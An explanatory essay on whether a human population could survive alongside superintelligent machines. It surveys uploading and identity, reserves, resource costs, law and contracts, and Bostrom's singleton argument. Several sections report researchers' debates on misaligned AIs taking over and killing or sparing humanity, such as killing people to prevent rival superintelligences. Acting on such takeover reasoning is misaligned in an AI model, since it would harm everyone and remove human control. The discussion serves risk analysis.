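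A reader's comment under the essay points out that human development has so far gone in the opposite direction. As people escaped hunger and drudgery, they kept music and storytelling, and most now have more time for both. This is mildly encouraging, but nobody in that period could merge or copy minds. Sotala expects every attempt to control the process to fail and humanity to eventually vanish.

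### Whether the changed person is still the same person

Many people would not consider it a loss to become something else if they survived the change. Chalmers imagines a man called Dave, who has one per cent of his brain replaced with silicon every month. After one month he is surely still Dave, and each month he is the same person as the month before. If *a* is the same person as *b*, and *b* is the same person as *c*, then *a* is the same person as *c*. So after a hundred months, the wholly silicon Dave is still Dave. Anyone who denies this has to hold that one of the replacements killed him, or that he survived each one only to a degree.

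Nondestructive uploading suggests the opposite. Suppose a scanner produces a digital Dave while the biological Dave gets up and goes home. We would naturally say that the one who goes home is Dave, with a right to his house and his friends, and that the other is a copy. If so, it is hard to see how destroying the original could turn the copy into Dave. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, and he would happily choose it over life in an increasingly slow biological body, but he would hesitate before destructive uploading. In 2020, philosophers were about twice as likely to call uploading death as survival.

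Dave's mind stays the same while its material changes, but people who enhanced themselves would alter their minds too. For example, a woman called Ruth might change one per cent of her traits, such as her memories, tastes, beliefs and abilities, every decade for a thousand years. If she changes only original traits, she has none left at the end. If the changes fall at random on old and new traits, she keeps about 37 per cent of the originals (0.99 to the power of 100). She drops below half after about 690 years and, if she continues, reaches one per cent after about 4,600.

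By the reasoning about Dave, Ruth is the same person throughout. In *Personal identity*, Derek Parfit (1971) held that identity is all-or-nothing in its logic but a matter of degree in its nature. He distinguished two relations between a person's earlier and later selves. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering what an earlier self did or carrying out what she intended. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of such links. Ruth at the end of the thousand years is fully continuous with Ruth at the start, because she keeps 99 per cent of her traits from each decade to the next. But the later Ruth is only weakly connected to the earlier one, or not connected at all.

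Parfit thought that continuity might matter somewhat, but that connectedness was perhaps more important. If so, the more distant a successor is, the less reason Ruth has at the start to regard what happens to that successor as happening to herself. The philosopher David Lewis went further. As *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) explains, he held that a body that outlived its psychological connections would later house a different person.

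Ruth changes much more slowly than ordinary people do. A woman of ninety may have very little in common with the girl she was at five, yet few would say that the girl had died. But Ruth has a thousand years in which to change, and she may replace human traits with ones no human has had. She could stop being human and still be the same person, much as a girl is still the same person when she stops being a child. When this happened would depend on which traits she changed. She might lose the wish to have human children in the first decade, or it might be among the last traits she lost.

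### When everyone survives but there are no more children

Humanity has outlasted everyone born before 1900, but if everyone integrated, humanity could end even though every person survived. For example, the last human child might be born in 2100, and everyone might begin a gradual replacement like Dave's by the age of thirty. The last human childhood would then end in about 2118, the last person would start replacing her brain by 2130, and nobody would have a biological brain by 2139. This could happen without anyone dying, and if Chalmers is right about gradual uploading, everyone would still exist. Each person might be pleased with her own decision, and human children could stop being born without anyone ever having decided that they should.

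Personal survival is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for human continuity. Chalmers asks whether he would survive uploading, but even a fully satisfying answer would not settle what happens to the human population. Some futures are hard to classify. A woman with a silicon brain and an otherwise human body might still bear a human child, who would grow up and then get a silicon brain as her mother had. Humans would still be born in such a society, but perhaps they would only be the young of another kind of being.

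This kind of ending might be easier to undo than a massacre. Post-humans who remembered being human and had kept records of human genes could start human births again. But they would have to want to, and some of the changes Sotala describes would remove the traits that might make them want it.

### People who refuse

Some people will refuse to become something else. Many will believe, as many philosophers do, that uploading would kill them, and others will object on religious grounds or simply like the life they have. Even people interested in having their bodies frozen are divided about uploading. *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2* found that 43 per cent of respondents cared as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves today. The author was baffled that the figure was so high, but it is still less than half of an unusually sympathetic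 group.

Humanity could continue even if very few people refused to transform. If one person in a thousand refused, out of eight billion, eight million humans would remain, more than were alive when farming began. The arguments for transformation therefore support the view that most people will transform, but they extend to all of humanity only if refusal does not last.

Chalmers gives one reason to think that refusal to upload would not last. He allows that some groups may go on believing that gradual uploading kills people, but he expects their belief to come to seem "faintly ridiculous". Ridicule persuades some people, but religious communities have kept beliefs for centuries that their neighbours found ridiculous. Sotala gives a stronger reason, which is that competition could displace people without changing their minds. Its strength depends on whether those who changed would want what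 the refusers had, and whether anything would stop them from taking it. Refusal also has to be renewed in each generation, because the children of refusers can choose to upload. People who upload may never be able to go back, so even a small rate of leaving would add up over ten thousand years.

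## The view that humans can live on beside superior beings

If millions of people refuse to change, and enough of their children refuse too, they will still need land, food and air. In a world with superintelligence, they will have these only as long as stronger beings leave them alone. Several writers think stronger beings could do so for a very long time, though they give different reasons. The stronger beings might be curious about humans, fond of them or bound by law, or they might find that keeping a few billion humans takes almost none of their resources.

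### Bernal's two humanities

The physicist J. D. Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), expected scientists to settle space and to replace much of their own bodies with machinery. He expected most people to hate the idea, and admitted to some distaste himself. He thought the conflict between the "humanizers" and the "mechanizers" might end without a winner because the species would split in two, an outcome he called di-morphism.

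Bernal expected humanity to split partly because evolution seldom moves a whole group from one way of life to another. Some fish became land animals, but more stayed in the sea. A split would also be easier than changing everyone. He thought perhaps a tenth of the world's population, the scientists and those who thought like them, would go ahead. The rest, enjoying peace and plenty, would leave them alone until it was too late to stop them. He gave his general scheme about an even chance.

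In 1929, two things still kept the human species from splitting. Science had to recruit from the whole population, because nobody could tell which infants would become geniuses, and scientists had the same loyalties as other people. Bernal expected both to weaken as scientific institutions grew rich and independent. If machines do the research, science will no longer need human recruits.

Bernal saw that if humanity split into changed and unchanged kinds, there might not be room for both, and the better organised changed beings might reduce the numbers of the others until they were no longer a serious inconvenience. The changed could avoid this by moving into space and leaving the Earth to the old humanity. The Earth might then become "a human zoo" so cleverly run that its inhabitants did not know they were in one. Their keepers would be distant relatives who wanted to observe them and experiment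 on them. People could enjoy their bodies, practise the arts and follow their religions, but they would have no say in anything the keepers cared about.

The weak point of this view is the superior beings' motive for keeping humans. Curiosity would last only while they had something left to learn, and they could probably learn most of it from a few thousand people or from a simulation. A few thousand people having children would still be a continuing human population, but a simulation would not.

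### Preserves, zones and parents

A reserve is territory or resources set aside so that humans can live undisturbed, and it need not depend on curiosity. In writings of the 1990s, Moravec imagined Earth as a preserve where people would live in comfortable retirement, funded by taxes on robot-run companies. Laws built into the robots would protect these people. They could do almost anything except become more than human, and anyone who wanted to do that would have to leave for space. This rule would keep the most ambitious competitors away from Earth. But the exiles and the machines in space would soon be far stronger than anyone on Earth, and only their own restraint would keep them away. Moravec expected the expanding machine minds to absorb Earth eventually.

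The physicist Max Tegmark describes a dozen possible aftermaths of superintelligence in *Life 3.0* (2017), and humans live beside superior beings in several of them. In his "libertarian utopia", property rights protect everyone. The planet has zones for machines, mixed zones, and zones for humans only, where people live as they like and machines as clever as they are may not enter. Humans own little compared with the machines, but enough to live well. This could end legally, if owners went on selling land until no human zone was left, or illegally, if the machines stopped respecting titles that nobody could force them to respect. In the scenario Tegmark calls "zookeeper", an all-powerful AI keeps some humans for purposes of its own. They are alive but unhappy, and can do only what it permits, for as long as it wants them. (His "benevolent dictator" and "protector god" put everyone under a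 single AI that means well, which is a different proposal.)

In a 2025 talk, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that future beings will differ greatly in power and intelligence, and that we should aim for "healthy asymmetric" relations like the one between parent and child. A parent could easily crush a small child, but a good parent protects the child, gives it room to explore, and overrules it only on the few things it cannot judge. Humans cared for in this way could have their own families, work and politics.

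The comparison is useful because it shows that a huge difference in power doesn't have to lead to abuse. But children normally grow up, and humans who stayed human would never catch up with their guardians. Parents also love their children because ancestors who neglected theirs left fewer descendants, and it is unclear whether the way machines are made would produce such a strong bond. Since humans will have made the machines, a closer comparison may be an adult looking after an elderly parent. That care is often devoted, but it ends within a decade or two, when the parent dies. A human population would need care that never ended, for people the original carers had never met.

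### The price of Earth's sunlight

All of these arrangements require the stronger side to give something up. Many people, especially supporters of effective accelerationism, argue that the amount is too small to matter because Earth is a tiny part of the solar system.

Suppose that machines surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) and leave a gap so that Earth still gets its light. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so by the time its light has travelled Earth's distance *d*, it covers a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *r*, catches what falls on a disc of area π*r*². The share of the Sun's output that the machines give up is therefore

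π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (*r* / 2*d*)² = (6.37 × 10⁶ m / 2.99 × 10¹¹ m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or 4.5 parts in ten billion. The gap has to follow Earth, however. If the collectors could not turn aside as Earth went by, the machines would have to keep clear the whole band that it crosses in a year. That is about 4 parts in 100,000, nearly a hundred thousand times as much, though still a small price.

Keeping people alive without the rest of the biosphere would take much less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 billion watts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. (Growing food wastes most of the light that falls on a field, so the real figure would be higher.)

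The Sun's mass, rather than its light, may be the main resource that superior beings would give up to keep humans alive. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and a civilisation that wanted mass for its computers might take the Sun apart. Leaving it intact for our sake would then mean giving up nearly all the mass nearby. But Earth doesn't need the whole Sun. Machines could light the planet by fusing hydrogen, and would use about 90 billion tonnes of it in ten thousand years. The Sun's mass is more than twenty thousand trillion times that.

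Sparing humans could also delay a superintelligence's expansion. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, considers machines that expand their industry as fast as they can, perhaps boiling the oceans in the process. He guesses that keeping humans alive through this would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. A later start puts some distant galaxies out of reach, because the universe is expanding, but he estimates the loss at well under a billionth of what the machines could ever obtain. Saving Earth itself would mean a larger loss than keeping people in shelters, though probably still less than a billionth. Keeping everyone only as uploads would mean the smallest loss, perhaps a trillionth, but would end the human population.

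These estimates of the resources humans would need also assume that the population stays about the same size. If it grew by one per cent a year, human bodies alone would need as much energy as all the sunlight reaching Earth after about 1,200 years, and as much as the Sun's entire output after about 3,400. A protector willing to give up only a tiny amount of resources would eventually have to limit births, unless people limited them first.

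### Why a low price is not a motive

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, accepts that Earth receives only 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, but not that superintelligences would therefore leave that light to humans. He applies the same fraction to the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune and gets about $77. Arnault could easily send you $77, but he won't unless he wants to, and far more things cost $77 than he could ever pay for. In the same way, the size of the solar system can help humans only if the machines already care about them a little.

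Yudkowsky argues that trade with a superintelligence would not ensure humanity's survival. David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But his result assumes that both countries continue to exist. It does not show that the weaker one can produce enough to pay for the land and sunlight it uses. After cars arrived, for example, people slaughtered many horses whose work no longer covered their upkeep.

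Some AIs might seek only a few gigawatts of power. Yudkowsky answers that a company would regard such an unambitious AI as a failure and build another, and that even an AI inclined to do little might find it convenient to build a more active one to serve it. A single superintelligence that set out to capture all the sunlight would end life on Earth unless others stopped it.

Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build a second, which might be a real threat to the first. Killing them could be easier than watching them forever. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, replies in a comment that a very powerful AI could deal with this danger using almost none of its resources. Another commenter suggests that it could provide several superintelligent guards for every living person. People guarded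 in this way could raise children but not do AI research. Christiano estimates that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. With so little to gain, he argues, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would determine whether it did so.

Soares responds that his post was only about an AI completely indifferent to humans. He and Christiano think that such an AI would probably kill everyone, and that sparing us would take few of its resources. They disagree about how likely an AI is to care slightly about humans, and about what that care would be like.

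### What a faint preference might buy

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, published on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it is an illusion to hope for a comfortable human future from an AI that cares about humans only a little. Suppose that an AI has billions of preferences, one of which is for "free people getting what they want", and spends a billionth of the universe on it. Those resources might be enough, but the AI's other preferences would affect how it used them. People who love nature might still want to remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that liked humans might want to change them too. It might hold them to the values of the 2020s forever. It might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity to be destroyed, or keep people apart so that they could not kill each other. It might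 decide that human bodies took up too much matter, and run everyone as software.

An AI could also value humans for something they produce, such as art or true statements. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from the same website, compares this with chicken farming. Farmers keep chickens for their eggs, but they have bred them to lay faster, and many keep them in miserable conditions because that is cheapest. An AI that valued humans as a source of true statements would have a similar reason to breed more productive humans and house them cheaply. It would have no reason to keep them once it found a better source.

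Some of these futures would be terrible even though humans kept being born, just as chickens are extremely numerous despite how they are treated. People held to the values of the 2020s would go on having children, but people kept apart or turned into software would not. An AI might also care only about the people alive when it took power, and look after them perfectly without providing for anyone born later. Soares has described the future that a slightly kind AI might give us as small, limited and eventually childless. But an AI that respected what people wanted would have to consider that many of them want children.

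### How likely a little kindness is

Christiano's hope rests mainly on the one example we have, which is humans. We are far stronger than other animals, and most of us care at least slightly about what happens to weaker creatures. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano points out that people would spend much more to protect the environment, or to respect gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Developers train AI systems to imitate humans and reward them for treating people well. This training may not produce an AI that anyone should trust with the world, but Christiano finds it hard to be confident that it would produce one with no concern for us.

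He also thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares exaggerate how precise this concern would have to be. Someone who tries to help and sees that the recipient hates the help will normally try something else. Soares replies that people's preferences are not very consistent. They might agree to each of a long series of changes and end up with a result they would have rejected at the start.

An AI's kindness might also not survive an increase in its power. In *A lot of people want kids*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but most people want children, not the spread of their genes. If doctors could replace a child's DNA with something that prevented all disease, many parents would eventually accept, even though the child would no longer carry their genes. Similarly, an AI trained to be kind might want something that only accompanied kindness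 during training, and stop being kind once technology let it get that thing another way. Humans may also be a poor model for a kind AI. A comment under *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* points out that someone with a sliver of human kindness could be anyone from Buddha to Stalin.

Humans have wiped out many species, which counts against Christiano's example. But *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* notes that, now that preservation is a common concern, the species in danger are those that take a lot of resources to preserve. It predicts that humanity will survive without power, as long as the AIs favour human welfare at least slightly.

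The machines might also keep humans alive because someone else would reward them for it. Greenblatt suggests that they may one day meet aliens who would give them something for having done so. He and Christiano also take seriously a kind of trade between parties that never meet. If humans somewhere in the universe stay in control of their machines and become very powerful, they could run simulations of AIs that believe they have defeated humanity, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that really had defeated humanity could not be certain that it was outside such a simulation, so it might spare a few people as a precaution, since this would take few of its resources. Soares finds most of these hopes implausible. He does think that an AI might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but that would preserve a record of humanity rather than a population.

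Assuming that misaligned AIs have already taken over, Greenblatt roughly estimates an 85 per cent chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a 70 per cent chance that the motive would exist and be enough. It might fail if the AIs were very impatient, were racing one another, or never acted on it. After adding the risks that AIs would kill people to win power or would actively want people dead, he estimates a 25 per cent chance of extinction, with about half of the people now living killed on average.

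Others disagree by a wide margin. One reader of the post puts the chance that the machines would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, because humans would fight back rather than wait for industrial expansion to kill them. Since guesses range from about 10 to 85 per cent, the argument that keeping humans alive would take few resources is a reason to doubt that extinction is certain, but it offers little assurance of safety.

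Even Greenblatt's 75 per cent chance of avoiding extinction includes outcomes in which the human population does not last. He counts humanity as extinct only if the takeover leads to everyone's death within 300 years. He does not count people who agree to become uploads as dead, or an informed decision by humans to stop existing as extinction.

### Hanson's law and Chalmers's ants

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson says that people worry too much about what machines will value. He asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would look for a place where they could prosper without fear of robbery or murder, and would pay little attention to how its inhabitants answered surveys about their values. In his view, while machines are roughly as capable as people, we should want them to be productive and law-abiding partners. Once they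 are far more capable, we will be like retirees choosing a country, who have little to sell and mainly need neighbours who respect their property. Hanson thinks humans could do well for a long time if the machines used the same law with us as among themselves.

Chalmers answered in a footnote that a machine much more powerful than us, with very different values, would have little reason to obey our laws, and that its own laws might not "protect us any better than our laws protect ants".

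In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson proposes a way to make such laws harder to abandon. Older generations would pay younger ones, by contract, to support them later and to preserve particular loyalties, and courts would enforce these contracts strictly for everyone. Later machines would hesitate to break them because their own economy would depend on contracts, and if some contracts failed, people and machines might stop trusting the rest.

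Chalmers doubted that humans would have enough to offer, or that machines would have much incentive to respect the existing legal system. Both depend on what the machines want, so he concluded that their values would still be crucial. He also mentioned what happened when invading societies met indigenous ones, which is a problem for Hanson's view. In the nineteenth century, the United States broke many of its treaties with Native American nations, yet its merchants and banks kept trusting contracts with one another. They could tell which promises the country could break safely, and machines probably could too.

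Ants are not a perfect comparison either. We never made a contract with ants, whereas machines will start out under human law, and may hold property and trade under it for some time. Human claims would be safest if the same companies and funds served both humans and machines, so that nobody could cancel the humans' share without alarming the other owners. (Whether people could live on such property is a large question in itself.)

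Machines could also end the human population without breaking contracts or violating the rights of anyone alive. A reader of Hanson's post imagines a hundred trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. They would pay for the oxygen of everyone already alive, but anyone born later would have to buy it at the market price, which could make having a child unaffordable.

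In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes working on both the machines' values and the law. He suggests training superintelligent systems to be very averse to risk, paying them for their work, and building institutions that let humans make credible contracts with them. A machine that disliked risk would prefer a reliable income to an attempt to seize power that might fail. But if machines became certain that they would win, they would keep their promises to humans only if they wanted to or if something stronger than any of them forced them to.

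## The view that human survival needs one governing order

Anything strong enough to hold every machine to its promises would be the strongest power in the world. Bostrom (2004) argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* that, under certain conditions, only such a power could stop competition from destroying what people value. He considered what happens in the long run when beings who enjoy their lives share a world with beings who only work and multiply. His argument doesn't depend on machines being hostile or breaking contracts.

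### The argument and its condition

Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. On this view, we can trust evolution to go on producing good things because it has already produced consciousness, language and reason. Bostrom thinks this record is weaker evidence than it looks. If life died out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began before anyone intelligent appeared, everyone who wondered about evolution would still live on one of the other planets and look back on a long run of success. Even if the rise of intelligence was nearly inevitable, the conditions that favoured it may not last.

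The rest of the argument can be set out in six steps:

1. If nobody steers evolution, the traits that spread will be those that help their bearers gain resources and multiply.
2. Once people can copy and redesign minds, traits such as consciousness, play and love may be a handicap.
3. In that case, minds without these traits will crowd out minds that have them, unless someone stops such minds from arising or changes which traits pay.
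4. Nobody can reliably stop them from arising, except perhaps by freezing society.
5. A power with rivals cannot change which traits pay for long, because doing so makes it less productive and its rivals overtake it.
6. So only a power without rivals can save the traits.

Such a power is a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level.

Bostrom leaves open whether consciousness and play will become handicaps. That depends on the fitness landscape, meaning how well beings with each possible set of traits would survive and multiply under given conditions. He says we have "no strong reason either for or against" assuming that the landscape is unfavourable. He concludes only that if it is, nothing short of a singleton can prevent disaster in the long run. Someone who gave an unfavourable landscape a 10 per cent chance could accept the rest of his argument and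 still think that we will probably never need a singleton. Bostrom treats whether anyone should try to create one now as a separate question.

### The mindless outsourcers

In Bostrom's first scenario, some people upload themselves and make many copies. Researchers then learn to separate a mind into modules, such as the part that does arithmetic, and to connect them to modules from other minds. Modules built to a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more. Sotala borrowed this example, in which uploads rent one ability after another and finally hand over even their decisions.

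Uploads that went on doing their own thinking might enjoy it, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they would be less efficient than their neighbours and would lose ground. The result could be an enormously complex economy with nobody in it. We don't think a multinational company feels anything beyond what its staff feel, and the company-like organisations in this economy would have no staff.

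Bostrom says this might not happen if modules work well together only when they closely fit one another, because the most efficient bundle might then be about the size of a human mind. He sees no strong reason to expect such a close fit to be necessary, since human-type minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons. The scenario also depends on a network of rented modules not being conscious, which a functionalist need not accept.

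### All work and no fun

Minds might stay conscious and still lose most of what makes life worth living. Bostrom lists humour, love, games, art, dancing, friendship and parenthood among the things people enjoy for their own sake. People enjoy them because such tastes once helped their ancestors. In his second scenario, the beings that do best work nonstop at dull, repetitive tasks to improve some measure of output in its eighth decimal place.

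Bostrom answers the objection that people in rich countries have more leisure than their ancestors did by arguing that we live in an evolutionary disequilibrium. Our desires evolved in other conditions and do not maximise our offspring in today's. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and hardly anyone does. Incomes have risen for two centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population, which was possible because people reproduce slowly and many want few children.

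Uploads could remove both limits. Bostrom thinks their numbers might double in days or less. If one upload and all its copies each made only one copy a week, there would be 2⁵² uploads after a year, or about 4.5 quadrillion, which is more than half a million for every human now alive. Even an economy that doubled every month would be only 4,096 times larger by then. Income per head would fall until most uploads could barely pay for the hardware they ran on, and one that took an afternoon off to play music might no longer be able to.

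Bostrom doubts that art and jokes would survive as ways of showing off. Human wit may work like a peacock's tail, which is useful because only a healthy peacock can carry one. But much display in nature serves to attract mates, and beings that copy themselves don't need mates. They could also prove their qualities with fewer resources, much as a bank judges a borrower by accounts rather than by an expensive watch. And some displays have little value in themselves. For example, Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

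### Two ways to lose a competition

Bostrom uses the term eudaemonic agents for beings who keep consciousness and the kinds of interests that make life worthwhile. Fitness-maximisers are beings with whatever traits or aims best help them gain resources and multiply. A fitness-maximiser might or might not be conscious, and might be cruel, kind or indifferent.

Fitness-maximisers could outcompete eudaemonic agents by taking everything they have, so that the eudaemonic agents die out, or merely by growing faster. In the second case, the eudaemonic agents might live on for ever in undiminished numbers, but their share of the population and its wealth would keep shrinking. *On Evolved Values*, by Robin Hanson, says that those who decline to compete can pursue the values they have now, but must accept that tendencies like theirs will be a declining fraction of the future.

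Bostrom would count a shrinking share as a disaster too, because the fitness-maximisers would use up matter and sunlight that could have supported better lives. But eight billion people could go on raising children for a million years while their share of the world's wealth fell to a trillionth. His argument that only a singleton can prevent disaster therefore relies on a much higher standard than human survival. A shrinking share would threaten survival only if the weaker side could not hold on to what it has. Bostrom thinks it questionable whether it could in the long run, but he does not show that it couldn't.

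### Why smaller measures would fail

Persuading most people to choose the better life would not be enough, because the few who preferred to multiply would eventually become the majority. Bostrom thinks some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

Careful copying would not prevent every dangerous change either. Uploads could check each copy against the original and use error-correcting codes to make accidental mutations extremely rare. But a mind also changes as it learns, grows and adds abilities, and modules combined in new ways may behave unexpectedly. To rule out all dangerous changes, a society might have to ban experiment, enhancement and reorganisation. Bostrom considers such a static world undesirable in itself.

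Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that people who value the better life would preserve it by paying for it. Powerful fitness-maximisers might rob them, either openly or by getting governments to pass unfair laws. These people's values might also change over the generations, and their numbers would dwindle unless as many people adopted their values as abandoned them. Finally, everyone might want eudaemonic agents to exist in the far future but leave someone else to pay for it, since one person's contribution makes almost no difference.

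A government can deal with free riders by taxing everyone. But a government with rivals faces the same competition from other countries. Suppose two countries start equally rich, but one grows at 3 per cent a year and the other, which protects music and leisure, grows at 2 per cent. After five hundred years the first will be about 130 times as rich as the second. The second country's government can foresee this, so it may have to drop its policy long before then.

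Real countries seem to have more freedom than this. Assadi (2023), in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer and the restrictions probably hold back their economies. He suspects that such freedom is temporary. Technology now changes so fast that conditions change before competition can weed out inefficient practices. If progress levelled off, there would be enough time for competition to do so.

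### What a singleton is and how it could help

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and must have effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

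The definition of a singleton covers much more than world government. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine too strong for anyone to challenge, and an uploaded mind that has made itself superintelligent and taken over. A singleton might also have no ruler, if all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values or if a moral code spread that told its followers to favour one another. Once enough people followed the code and could detect those who didn't, everyone else would have an incentive to join.

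A singleton could change which traits are most profitable without banning anything. Bostrom prefers taxing outsourcing and subsidising whole minds to an outright ban, because outsourcing would still be the best way to do many jobs. Suppose an outsourcer earns 100 units a year, a whole mind earns 80, and the type with the higher income multiplies faster. Without intervention, the outsourcers take over. Now suppose the singleton taxes each outsourcer 15 units and divides the money among the whole minds. If the two types are equally numerous, an outsourcer keeps 85 units and a whole mind has 95, so the whole minds multiply faster. As they become more common, each gets a smaller subsidy. The proportions stop changing when three-quarters of the population are whole minds, because both types then have 85 units.

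If a rival power levied no such tax, its outsourcers would keep all 100 units and outgrow everyone else. A singleton has no rivals, so it can accept the loss of output. It could also leave most fitness-maximisers alone and restrain only those that threatened to push out eudaemonic agents. Robots without feelings might produce wealth that others enjoyed.

In 2005 Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. People have moved from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and he extends the trend to its end. Assadi describes the same trend but adds that no state has ever ruled the whole world. He also notes that a world government that fell apart after a million years would have covered only a small part of the time that Earth has left to support life. That would be a serious failure for Bostrom's purpose. (How anyone could keep such an order stable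 is a hard problem of its own.)

### The danger of permanent tyranny

Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton might turn out badly and that "all the eggs are in one basket." When one state among many ruins its economy or oppresses its people, the others can limit the damage by invading or overtaking it, taking in its emigrants, or inspiring reform by example. None of this can happen when there is only one state. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, opposes world government because the people it harmed could not leave.

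The economist Bryan Caplan, on Econlib (2008), gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He acknowledges that the figure is a guess. The chance of lasting tyranny if a world government does form must be higher, since many futures contain no world government. In his account, a totalitarian regime lasts only if each generation of leaders finds successors who believe in it. He explained on Econlib (2005) that a regime with free neighbours must either expose its future leaders to them, which weakens the leaders' belief, or fall dangerously behind. A world regime would have no neighbours, so it could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind.

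The lack of rivals that would let a good singleton protect music and families would also let a bad one last. Bostrom replies that a singleton need not resemble a dictatorship. It could be democratic, or so limited that people hardly noticed it, and it could deliberately keep a variety of societies so that they could learn from one another's mistakes. But describing a good singleton does not ensure that we get one. He accepts that creating a singleton might increase the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime while reducing other risks.

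Tyranny would not necessarily end the human population, since people without power have always kept having children. But if a world ruler who no longer needed human labour decided to do without people, there would be no other country where they could survive.

### Whether several powers could do the job

Assadi thinks world government is one of three ways to keep competition from deciding the future. Several powers might instead coordinate, or defence might be so much easier than attack that each community could safely ignore the rest.

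Coordination without a ruler sometimes works. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered places, drew lots for them and moved along by one place each day. They watched one another, and no outside authority had to enforce the rules. Governments also limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Machines might be even better at keeping agreements, if they could show one another their code or jointly build robots to enforce a treaty. But the code of a large neural network may be as hard to read as a brain, and even readable code can hide a trick. Assadi cites a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote nuclear weapons inspection software that looked correct but was designed to give false results. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could have got credit for dismantling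 weapons it had kept.

The disagreement with Bostrom is partly about the meaning of "singleton". He counts both a stable alliance of leading powers and a self-enforcing moral code as singletons, so several powers would create one by making an agreement that none of them could break. If they could break it, he would expect competition to return.

A strong defence is a more distinct alternative because it requires no agreement. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers across the continents, but for a long time the sea kept them from the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where some islanders still live by hunting and gathering. Ships ended that protection, and the most isolated group now survives largely because India forbids outsiders to approach. India can do this despite having many rivals because leaving one small island alone takes almost none of its resources. The case suggests that a small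 human population might need only a strong protector that could keep it with few resources, though its survival would also depend on no stronger power replacing that protector.

Communities might also compete as hard as anyone until they were safe from attack, and only then live as they wished. That could work for patient machines or uploads. Humans could not compete that hard without ceasing to be human, so they would need machines that competed on their behalf and could be trusted to stop.

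Assadi turns the three ways out into a rough calculation. If competition decides the future whenever all three are missing, then

P(competition decides) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither).

Someone who put these at 50, 60 and 70 per cent would have to accept at least a 21 per cent chance of a future that almost nobody would have chosen, leaving aside the possibility that humanity dies out or loses control to machines first. Some of those futures might still contain human families, so this isn't an estimate of the chance that humanity ends.

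### Why a singleton would keep humans

Bostrom wants to preserve what is valuable, and he doesn't think this requires *Homo sapiens*. He writes that it seems to make no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. In a later version of the outsourcing scenario, which Raemon (2022) quotes in *Takeoff & Takeover*, he describes a world of economic marvels with nobody to enjoy them as "A Disneyland with no children." The missing children stand for conscious beings of any kind, whether digital or human.

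A singleton that followed Bostrom's aims exactly could let the human population end. He would like eudaemonic agents to hold as many resources as possible. If an upload could live as good a life on a tenth of the resources a human needs, a singleton that wanted as many good lives as possible would have a reason to create uploads instead of human babies. It might still protect the humans already alive but provide no resources for new ones.

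A singleton could use the same tools to protect humans as such. It could subsidise human families as easily as whole minds, or guarantee humans land that nobody else could buy. Whether it did so would depend on what its founders wanted and whether later rulers kept the policy. Founders who were ordinary people hoping for grandchildren would probably ask for this protection, and it would use very little of the resources of a power that controlled the solar system.

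A world government would also need the right goal. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries about one that is competent but has the wrong goal. He imagines a government that runs on futarchy, his proposal that people vote on goals while betting markets pick the policies to achieve them. If its goal were to preserve itself for as long as possible and please its residents in the meantime, it might prevent any rival from arising while cultural change shrank the population "comfortably toward extinction", without oppression or competition from machines.

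## Whether competition would remove humans

Bostrom's case for a singleton rests on what competition among rivals would do. If competition rewards only whatever gains resources, a human population looks doomed, because people are slow, need a great deal of care and die easily. But humans could survive without winning the competition themselves if others competed on their behalf, as adults do for small children.

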